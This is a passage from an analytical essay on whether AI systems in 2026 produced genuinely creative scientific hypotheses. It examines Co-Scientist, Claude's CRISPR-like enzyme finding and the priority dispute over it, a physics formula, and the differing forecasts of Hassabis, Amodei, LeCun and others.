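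In every case, people chose the disease and the kind of answer they wanted, the system proposed candidates, and people decided which to test. The experiments confirmed effects on cells, which is still far from a treatment. Even so, the proposed use of KIRA6 seems to be a genuine, if modest, new hypothesis, and it counts against Hassabis's September 2025 remark, taken literally, that AI couldn't come up with one. He would probably agree, since he co-authored the revised paper, which credits Co-Scientist with "demonstrably novel research hypotheses". But a new use for a known compound doesn't refute his separate claim about breakthroughs.

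### The bacterial gene-transfer hypothesis

Co-Scientist's best-known result concerns how genes for antibiotic resistance spread between bacteria. José Penadés and Tiago Costa, of Imperial College London, study cf-PICIs, which are pieces of DNA found inside bacteria that move between them with the help of phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A phage has a head that holds its DNA and a tail that recognises a bacterium and injects the DNA into it. cf-PICIs make their own heads but no tails.

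The puzzle was why the same cf-PICIs turn up in several species of bacteria when most phages infect only a narrow range. The Imperial group had found the answer but not yet published it. The cf-PICI heads can attach to tails from different phages, and each kind of tail gives them access to different bacteria.

The researchers asked Co-Scientist how cf-PICIs could exist in so many species. Within two days, its top-ranked hypothesis was that cf-PICIs interact with the tails of diverse phages. Penadés told the BBC he was so surprised that he asked Google whether it had access to his computer, and Google said it did not.

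Gottweis and colleagues write that the system had only minimal background information, but this information included a large part of the answer. In 2023 the Imperial group and others had published a paper whose title says that a family of these elements "only steals bacteriophage tails to spread in nature". New Scientist reported that the researchers had given Co-Scientist this paper. Penadés told the magazine that everything had already been published in separate pieces, which the system had put together.

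The remaining step was the idea that the tails could come from phages that infect different species. The question was a clue, because it was about how the elements cross between species, and the 2023 paper had already shown that the elements depend on tails to spread. The step seems to have been much harder for the specialists in the laboratory, who had other explanations to consider and needed experiments before they could believe this one. Boden would probably call the step combinational creativity.

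Hassabis's Einstein test would count a rediscovery as long as the system did not already know the answer, so it matters little that people found the answer first. The more serious limitation is that people had chosen the puzzle and knew it had a solution. They had also finished the experiments that confirmed the mechanism, so the AI's hypothesis didn't lead to a discovery.

### The enzyme system that resembles CRISPR

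Anthropic's enzyme finding began with a much more open question. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* that Claude had made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes a search in which scientists chose to study reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They gave Claude Mythos 5 a single brief, to find new systems built around these enzymes in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. One agent planned and carried out each task, a second reviewed it, and the agents could start new tasks. The search took 949 agent sessions over 21.5 hours and produced 19 reports for people to read.

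One agent made the discovery during a side investigation. While reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme in a phage, it wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature before filing a report. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues argue that ordinary software could have missed the pattern because it sorts DNA by features that researchers specified in advance. They also traced the agent's observation to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA.

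They named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. It consists of the enzyme, a partner gene and a row of 3 to 21 repeats, each about 200 DNA letters long. CRISPR also has a row of repeats, with short sequences between them that guide an enzyme to matching DNA. But ART lacks the genes that accompany CRISPR, so it resembles CRISPR only in layout. Anthropic's scientists found that the cell copies the row into separate short RNAs. In published data from one phage, these made up as much as 8% of the phage's RNA 15 minutes after infection, which suggests that the phage uses them. The scientists had not shown that the enzyme was active, and in early October nobody knew what the system did.

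The history of CRISPR shows how far Claude's finding may still be from a new theory in Hassabis's sense. Researchers in Japan reported CRISPR's strange repeats in 1987. In 2005, 18 years later, Francisco Mojica and others reported that the sequences between the repeats matched the DNA of viruses, and Mojica proposed that the system protected bacteria from infection. An experiment confirmed this in 2007, and the gene-editing tool followed in 2012. Claude's finding corresponds to the 1987 report, while a new theory would be closer to Mojica's proposal.

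Some biologists made the same point more angrily. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, mentions a widely shared post in which a biologist wrote that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. This is a fair objection to the word "discovery" in the announcement, but it slightly undervalues what the agent did, because noticing that something doesn't fit and deciding to pursue it is part of what scientists mean by taste. In Peirce's terms, Claude found the surprising fact that calls for an abduction, but the explanation is still missing.

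Yoon and colleagues suggest that the RNAs direct the enzyme, but it is less clear who came up with this idea. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026), people did not take part in the search but directed the analysis that followed, for which Claude wrote and ran the code.

### Had biologists in Copenhagen already found it?

According to Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who works in computational biology at the University of Copenhagen, he and his colleagues had already spent four years on these enzymes. Bot Mutiny reports that he first came across them in 2022, in very large phages, and that the team nicknamed them "jumbotrons". He said they had known about the repeats for more than a year. They had published nothing, but regularly used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared unpublished information with it.

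Mestre told CNN, "It is essentially the same finding" (Hunt, *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, October 2026). He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work and said he could not show that it had (Recul, *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?*, 2026). He thought it more likely that the search had involved more human guidance and existing knowledge than the word "autonomous" implied. He has nevertheless decided to stop using Claude (Martínez Ron, *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le ha robado*, 2026).

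Anthropic responded in September, telling The New York Times that it knew of no published work describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts, and that its molecular biology team had no access to those transcripts. The article also appeared in The Irish Times as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

Both accounts could be true. The DNA was in public databases and earlier studies had already identified the enzyme, so two groups studying the same stretch of DNA could easily notice the same repeats. Other specialists also seem to have been close to the finding. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the Times that "many of us know about these systems", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged that a Stanford team had earlier found a system similar in some ways. This makes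 a leak less necessary as an explanation and Claude's observation less remarkable.

As with the Imperial group's mechanism, the fact that Mestre got there first would not by itself make Claude's finding less creative. That depends on whether his information reached the model. Anthropic could test this by giving the same brief to a model that finished training before the Copenhagen team shared its work. If that model also stopped at the repeats, leakage would seem much less likely. If it didn't, the result would be harder to interpret, because an older model might be less capable.

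The team posted a preprint on bioRxiv on 11 October. Recul noted that, as of mid-October, nobody outside the two groups could compare their evidence because Mestre's work was still unpublished.

### A formula in physics

A physics result from February 2026, a few weeks after Hassabis spoke at Davos, is closer to a conjecture. It concerns gluons, the particles that carry the force holding quarks together. Physicists use quantities called amplitudes to calculate how likely gluons are to scatter off one another, and standard arguments implied that a certain class of these amplitudes was zero. Andrew Strominger and several colleagues found special conditions in which these amplitudes are not zero, and calculated them by hand for up to six gluons. OpenAI announced that its model GPT-5.2 Pro had simplified the complicated expressions that resulted, found a pattern and proposed a formula for any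 number of gluons. Another of the company's models then found a proof.

Here the AI clearly stated the conjecture before anyone had proved it. But people had found the surprising exception, asked for the general formula, and supplied the cases that revealed the pattern. The check was mathematical, so the result avoids the difficulty that biologists face.

AI systems are also proposing mechanisms that have to be tested against nature. *TianJi* (2026) describes a system for atmospheric science in which several researcher agents each propose a hypothesis and then try to refute one another's. A host agent scores the hypotheses after every round, partly for novelty, and a chief scientist agent makes the final choice. As in Co-Scientist, the debate can remove weak ideas, but it can't show whether the atmosphere behaves as the winning hypothesis predicts.

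### Why credit is hard to assign

The leukaemia experiment shows how people's choices can obscure how much an AI system contributed. Oncologists chose five of the system's 30 candidates, and three worked. If 18 of the 30 would have worked, a random choice of five would have done as well on average, and the system deserves nearly all the credit. If only those three would have worked, the oncologists' judgement was excellent and most of the system's suggestions were useless. The result fits both possibilities because the other 25 candidates were not tested in the laboratory.

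*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) recommends claiming only something correspondingly narrow, that in settings guided by experts, Co-Scientist generated candidates that laboratory tests supported. That claim is accurate, but the experiment reveals little about whether Co-Scientist or the experts deserve the credit, because a successful drug test doesn't show who thought of the drug. The unit distance proof in mathematics had some of the same problems, but outsiders could at least read the whole argument and look for the new idea in it.

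People can also steer an AI system before it starts work. Anthropic's report has six authors, and four are senior molecular biologists, as Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin pointed out to CNN. They knew that reverse transcriptases were a promising place to look, and that knowledge went into a brief that may be only a few lines long. Amodei wrote that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely". The transcripts can show which agent first found the repeats, but not what the scientists had learned from years of choosing problems, or which other searches they had considered and dropped.

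Unpublished work makes it even harder to establish what was new. A mathematician can search the literature for an earlier proof, and a famous open problem is very unlikely to have a solution that nobody has mentioned. Biologists often spend years on a finding before they publish it, so the best evidence that an idea is not new may be in a notebook or, as in Mestre's case, in a private conversation with the same AI.

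The delay also makes the lack of a confirmed theory from an AI weaker evidence for Hassabis's claim in biology than it would be in mathematics. If Claude or Co-Scientist had proposed an important new theory in biology in the spring of 2026, the decisive experiment might well still be under way in December.

Researchers could test the quality of the system's hypotheses separately from the judgement of the people who choose among them. They could publish the prompt and the system's full ranked list before any experiment begins, choose at random which candidates to test, and add an equal number from human experts. The laboratory staff would not know which candidates came from the system. Such a trial would need many more experiments than Google reported, and most would probably fail.

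## What researchers and forecasters think

A trial like that would take years, and in the meantime much of the debate rests on expert judgement. Experts disagree, but often about how strict the standard for creativity should be rather than about what AI can do today.

### The exchanges at Davos

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year and do "Nobel-level" research in several fields within two. Hassabis, who shared a stage with him, said there was a 50% chance of AGI within the decade, though not through systems built exactly like today's. Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, said in a separate talk that LLMs would never reach human-level intelligence. Kahn (2026) reported all three statements in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over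 how close human-level intelligence really is*.

Amodei and Hassabis were partly talking about different things. AlphaFold won Hassabis a Nobel Prize for solving a problem that people had posed, so an AI could do Nobel-level research for years without ever coming up with an important question. Amodei's more general forecasts also set a lower bar than Hassabis does, since Hassabis wants a system with all human cognitive abilities, "and I mean all". Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that at Davos a year earlier, Amodei had predicted AI would be "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" by early 2028 at the latest. That forecast could come true even if AI could not match Einstein's work on gravity, because both Einstein and the task were exceptional.

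They do disagree about speed, and Amodei's record so far is mixed. His deadline for software developers is January 2027, and companies still employ a great many of them. His forecast for research runs until January 2028. The proofs of 2026 make it look much stronger for mathematics than when he made it, but no AI result in biology or physics has come close to the standing of those proofs.

LeCun objects to the method. He argued that LLMs have succeeded because "language is easy", and pointed out that AI can pass the bar exam and write code, yet nobody has a domestic robot or a fully self-driving car. In his view, a system can't plan until it can predict the consequences of its actions, and it can't learn to do that from text alone. He left Meta in November 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, which is trying to build world models from video. He wants these models to predict at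 the level of objects and concepts, rather than pixel by pixel as some video models do.

LeCun's argument is reasonable for robots but has little to do with conjectures, because people can wonder how the prime numbers are distributed without handling physical objects. Ten months after he spoke, a mathematician and an LLM proved the Riemann hypothesis, while domestic robots were still only promised, so the two kinds of ability can evidently develop separately. His argument has more force for theories of physics, where it resembles Zahavy's.

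Kahn overstates the agreement between Hassabis and LeCun by grouping them as people who think LLMs are not a path to human-level intelligence. Hassabis listed particular gaps, including learning from only a few examples and better long-term memory, and guessed that one or two more breakthroughs might fill them. He also expects to keep building on the present models. In a June interview with Semafor's Reed Albergotti, transcribed in *DeepMind Chief Demis Hassabis Says Google’s Still Winning AI Talent* (2026), he said Google's video models would eventually feed into its foundation models.

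### Hassabis after January

At Stanford University in May, Hassabis told Jonathan Levin, the university's president, that he had been waiting for AI to come up with something novel before using it for science, and that AlphaGo's new strategies were the sign he needed (transcript in McDowell, 2026). But he added that "there's more levels of creativity than that", which reflects his ranking of extrapolation below invention.

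In the same talk he dated AGI to about 2030, give or take a year. His reasons were that AI agents had become useful in people's work in the year of the talk, and that several things he had expected later had already arrived. None of these reasons concerned asking better questions, so one can accept them all and still think that AI has made no progress towards a breakthrough conjecture.

The June interview took place at Cannes Lions, an advertising festival in France. In *Hassabis on the link between AI for art and AI for science*, Albergotti (2026) writes that AI needs a form of creativity it doesn't yet have if it is to revolutionise science. He reports that Hassabis describes true creativity as forming a new concept that does more than extrapolate from what people already know. Most of this is paraphrase, so the exact wording is weak evidence of what Hassabis said. If the paraphrase is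 accurate, it sets a slightly easier test for AI than the one he gave at Davos, where he asked for a new conjecture or theory and ruled out solutions to old problems. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, could pass the Cannes test if it introduced a really new concept.

Hassabis also said more about where new ideas might come from. In 2007, as a neuroscientist, he published a study of patients with damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain essential for memory. They had trouble both recalling the past and imagining rich scenes that had never happened. He concluded that memory and imagination seem to share a mechanism that builds scenes out of pieces. At Cannes he said, "Imagination is a type of simulation", and recalled designing games by picturing a child at the screen and working out where the child would get stuck. By June he was much closer to Zahavy's view that a scientist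 invents by simulating than he had been in the December podcast.

His account of imagination fits awkwardly with his account of true creativity. If imagination recombines pieces of memory, then people also make new things out of what they already have. He said almost exactly this when Albergotti asked about paying artists whose work goes into training data, replying that human creators take everything they have experienced and "remix all of that with our own creativity". The phrase "with our own creativity" is supposed to distinguish a person from a remixing machine, but it doesn't explain what the difference is.

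In an October profile in The Wall Street Journal, Hassabis shortened his forecast for AGI to two to three years, saying, "I'm updating nearer and nearer." InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the interview, adds that he still expects AGI to differ from current models by reasoning consistently and offering original ideas. So a month before the Riemann proof, he apparently still thought that AI lacked original ideas.

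His AGI forecasts changed much more over the year than his view of creativity did. In January he said AGI was five to ten years away. In April he thought it very likely within five years, according to *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a Chinese report comparing his statements. In May he told Axios that it could take four years or less. Between January and October, the earliest date in his range moved from 2031 to late 2028, and the latest from 2036 to late 2029. He had nearly returned to his January 2025 estimate of 2028 to 2030.

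Hassabis insists that AGI must include the highest levels of human creativity, so his shorter forecast means he now expects machines to have it by about the end of 2029. That is hard to reconcile with what he told Manyika earlier, in the *Dædalus* conversation, that conjectures and hypotheses would come from human experts for "the next decade or so". He seems to have kept his description of current systems but, without saying so, now expects it to remain true for much less time.

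In November, Hassabis spoke with Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, on the podcast Masters of Scale. According to a summary in 新浪网's *谷歌AI一号人物哈萨比斯最新访谈，RSI很可怕，AI主要作用应该是推进科学和医学* (2026), Hassabis discussed medicine, safety, consciousness and the danger of letting AI improve itself without human review. The summary doesn't mention creativity, but this is weak evidence, since the two men may just have talked about other subjects. It appeared on 15 November, five days before the Riemann proof was announced. Hassabis doesn't appear to have said publicly whether that proof, or the others that month, changed his mind. He had already ruled out solved conjectures as evidence of creativity, so he could consistently say that they hadn't.

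### Scientists after the Riemann proof

Other people have made Hassabis's argument since the proof. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about the risks of AI, describes an example in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine* (2026). At a social gathering six days after the announcement, a fellow researcher told him that AI was of course incapable of genuine creativity, and that this was why no AI had independently come up with a question comparable to the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström replied in his newsletter that people had never moved the goalposts so frantically.

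The complaint is fair against people who once said AI would never prove a great theorem and now say proofs don't count, but not against Hassabis, who set his standard before the proof. The unnamed researcher also went further than Hassabis by treating a lack of examples as a sign of what AI can never do. Mathematicians themselves have produced very few questions as fruitful as Riemann's. The systems able to prove famous conjectures were less than a year old, and their users had mostly asked them for proofs.

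Häggström had some reason to be pleased with his judgement. At a seminar in September 2025, someone asked him whether a human or an AI would solve the Riemann hypothesis, and he chose AI, while cautioning that he couldn't know. That was a good call, but one correct answer to a question with two options is weak evidence of forecasting skill. He had also predicted only that AI would be involved if anything happened soon, not whether a human or an AI would supply the ideas.

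Kit Yates, a British mathematician, goes further than Häggström about what AI has achieved. He expects people to remember the proof as the point when machines visibly passed them in "arguably the most difficult of human mental endeavours". Yet in *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), he argues for putting humans back at the centre of deciding which questions and answers matter. Someone can consistently think that AI is better at proving theorems and still want people to choose the theorems, because mathematics is partly for people. But this view is about who ought to choose, so it doesn't support Hassabis on whether AI could choose well.

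The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede raise a different objection in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They define a proof as something that people can share and understand, and that gives them insight, and they conclude that the AI proofs don't qualify. This is defensible for the Riemann proof as it stood in late November, since nobody had yet explained its hardest part. It doesn't fit the unit distance result, which mathematicians rewrote in a shorter form, or the Aaronson–Ambainis proof, which experts have worked through.

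Their definition also leaves the question of creativity open. The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan filled notebooks with formulas and seldom wrote down how he had found them, but nobody concludes that he lacked creativity. Other mathematicians proved many of the formulas, and the understanding came later. If number theorists eventually find a new concept in Claude's proof, that concept will have been there before anyone understood it.

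Among scientists who work on AI, Zahavy remains the clearest named supporter of Hassabis's view, but he wrote in January and works for the same company as Hassabis. Sébastien Bubeck's judgement is more telling, because he leads mathematics at OpenAI and played down the novelty of his own company's unit distance result when he had a commercial reason to do the opposite. He was speaking in May about one result, though, and may think differently after the autumn.

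### What the surveys asked

Anthropic published two surveys on 16 October 2026 under the title *The AI expectations gap*. In them, 91% of the staff members who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. Anthropic polled both groups in August, after the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture but before the autumn proofs.

The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, so the gap of 52 percentage points is less likely to come from staff knowing about abilities that the public hasn't heard of. Staff mostly seem to expect faster progress from the same starting point. They may be right, since they watch each new model arrive, but people also tend to join a company like Anthropic because they already believe AI will advance quickly. The figure also leaves out staff who didn't respond.

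The wording matters more than the percentages here, because respondents judged whether AI would be *capable* of such a discovery, which is a lower bar than making one that scientists have confirmed. A Nobel-level discovery also need not start with a question the AI came up with, as AlphaFold shows. A respondent who imagined an AI finding a cure for a disease that doctors had chosen could answer yes and still fully agree with what Hassabis said at Davos.

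In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, asked an outside panel when AI would reach a broader milestone, beating professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median answer of 2050 from experts and 2047 from superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction. Both dates assume that the milestone arrives this century.

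These answers look far more cautious than those of Anthropic's staff, but much of the difference may come from the question, because "every occupation" is a strict condition. If AI had a 99% chance of reaching the standard in each of 100 occupations by some date, and the chances were independent, it would have only a 37% chance of reaching it in all of them. Real occupations have a lot in common, so the true figure would be higher, but a single difficult occupation could still delay the milestone for years.

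The panel's standard is lower than Hassabis's in another respect, because a physicist at the 90th percentile will almost certainly never produce anything like general relativity. AI could pass the institute's test without inventing a great theory, or invent one and still fail the test because it does some ordinary office job badly. The panel's dates are therefore very weak evidence of when a machine might make a breakthrough conjecture. They are also already old, because the institute had finished most or all of its polling when OpenAI announced the unit distance result on 20 May 2026.

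### Two forecasts from November

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, wrote on 13 November that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, written a week before the Riemann proof, he gives the speed of progress in mathematics as a major reason for the change.

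Patel's forecast implies that Hassabis's "not yet" will stop being true by 2030, because an AI that matched the best expert in every field would have to match the theoretical physicists who come up with new theories. Hassabis himself now expects something close to this. Patel was not forecasting creativity in Hassabis's sense, however, and he gives no date for it.

Patel's argument is weakest where it moves from mathematics to every field. In mathematics, a computer can give a model reliable feedback. According to the summary of his conversation with Hoffman, Hassabis singled out mathematics, code and games as areas where AI can improve in this way. Much AI research also has a score to aim at, which makes Patel's nearer forecast more plausible than his broader one. But Claude Opus 5.0 lost its advantage over human experts when Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule, and a physicist looking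 for a new theory has no scoring rule at all.

Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, expects a longer wait. In a debate Patel published on 27 November as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds better and better AI, would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation was 2040. He spoke a week after the Riemann proof, so a well-informed person could evidently take it into account and still expect the rest to take many years.

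Erdil wasn't forecasting creativity either. Full automation requires AI to do everything people do at work, and AI could make a great conjecture long before that. Such a conjecture also doesn't require an intelligence explosion, since a model only slightly better than today's might come up with it. So it would be wrong to count Erdil as a supporter of Hassabis's claim or to treat Patel's change of mind as a refutation of it.

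### Who gains from which answer

Most of the best-known people in this debate have a commercial interest in it. Hassabis says that AGI needs new research, and at Cannes he claimed that Google has "by far the biggest and broadest research bench". He said that Google made about 90% of the big breakthroughs behind modern AI. He also told an audience of advertisers, who might buy Google's video models, that a full AGI must understand the physical world and that these models are a step towards that. Since August he has been Alphabet's chief scientist, a new post devoted to developing AGI, according to ENIKOS's *Google* (2026). A high standard for AGI suits him because it means that none of Google's rivals has met it.

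LeCun would gain if LLMs turned out to be a dead end, because his company is building an alternative. Anthropic and OpenAI gain if customers and investors believe their systems will soon match the best scientists. Hassabis made a similar point at Stanford, where he said, without naming anyone, that some of his peers were "way too certain" and might have "ulterior motives" for their messages, such as raising money. He was mainly criticizing predictions about AI's effects on society, but he had just made a confident prediction himself, that AGI would arrive in 2030, give or take a year.

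People outside the companies also have interests. Mathematicians who say a proof must give humans insight are defending a definition that preserves their profession's purpose. Häggström has warned for years that AI could become dangerously powerful, so evidence of its power makes his warnings look better founded.

None of this shows that anyone is wrong. LeCun may well have started his company because he already believed his argument. Dismissing opinions because of the speaker's interests would also mean dismissing both Hassabis and Amodei, though one of them should turn out to be closer to the truth about the timing of Nobel-level research. It is more useful to look for statements that go against the speaker's interest, such as Bubeck's, and for forecasts with a date.

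Company insiders do have one advantage, because they see systems before anyone else, and that advantage has probably grown. In *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* (Albergotti, 2026), Hassabis says commercial pressure now stops companies from sharing some of their research as openly as before. An outsider in April could not have known how good OpenAI's unreleased model was at geometry.

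But private knowledge doesn't explain the disagreement at Davos very well. Employees of the leading laboratories told Albergotti that researchers change companies so often that the findings are effectively public. Hassabis doubts that secrecy is so harmless, but if the employees are even roughly right, he and Amodei had similar evidence in January and interpreted it differently. Seeing the systems early also didn't give Hassabis much warning of their progress. In January he welcomed the early Erdős results as useful but far from invention, and four months later a rival's model disproved one of Erdős's best-known conjectures.
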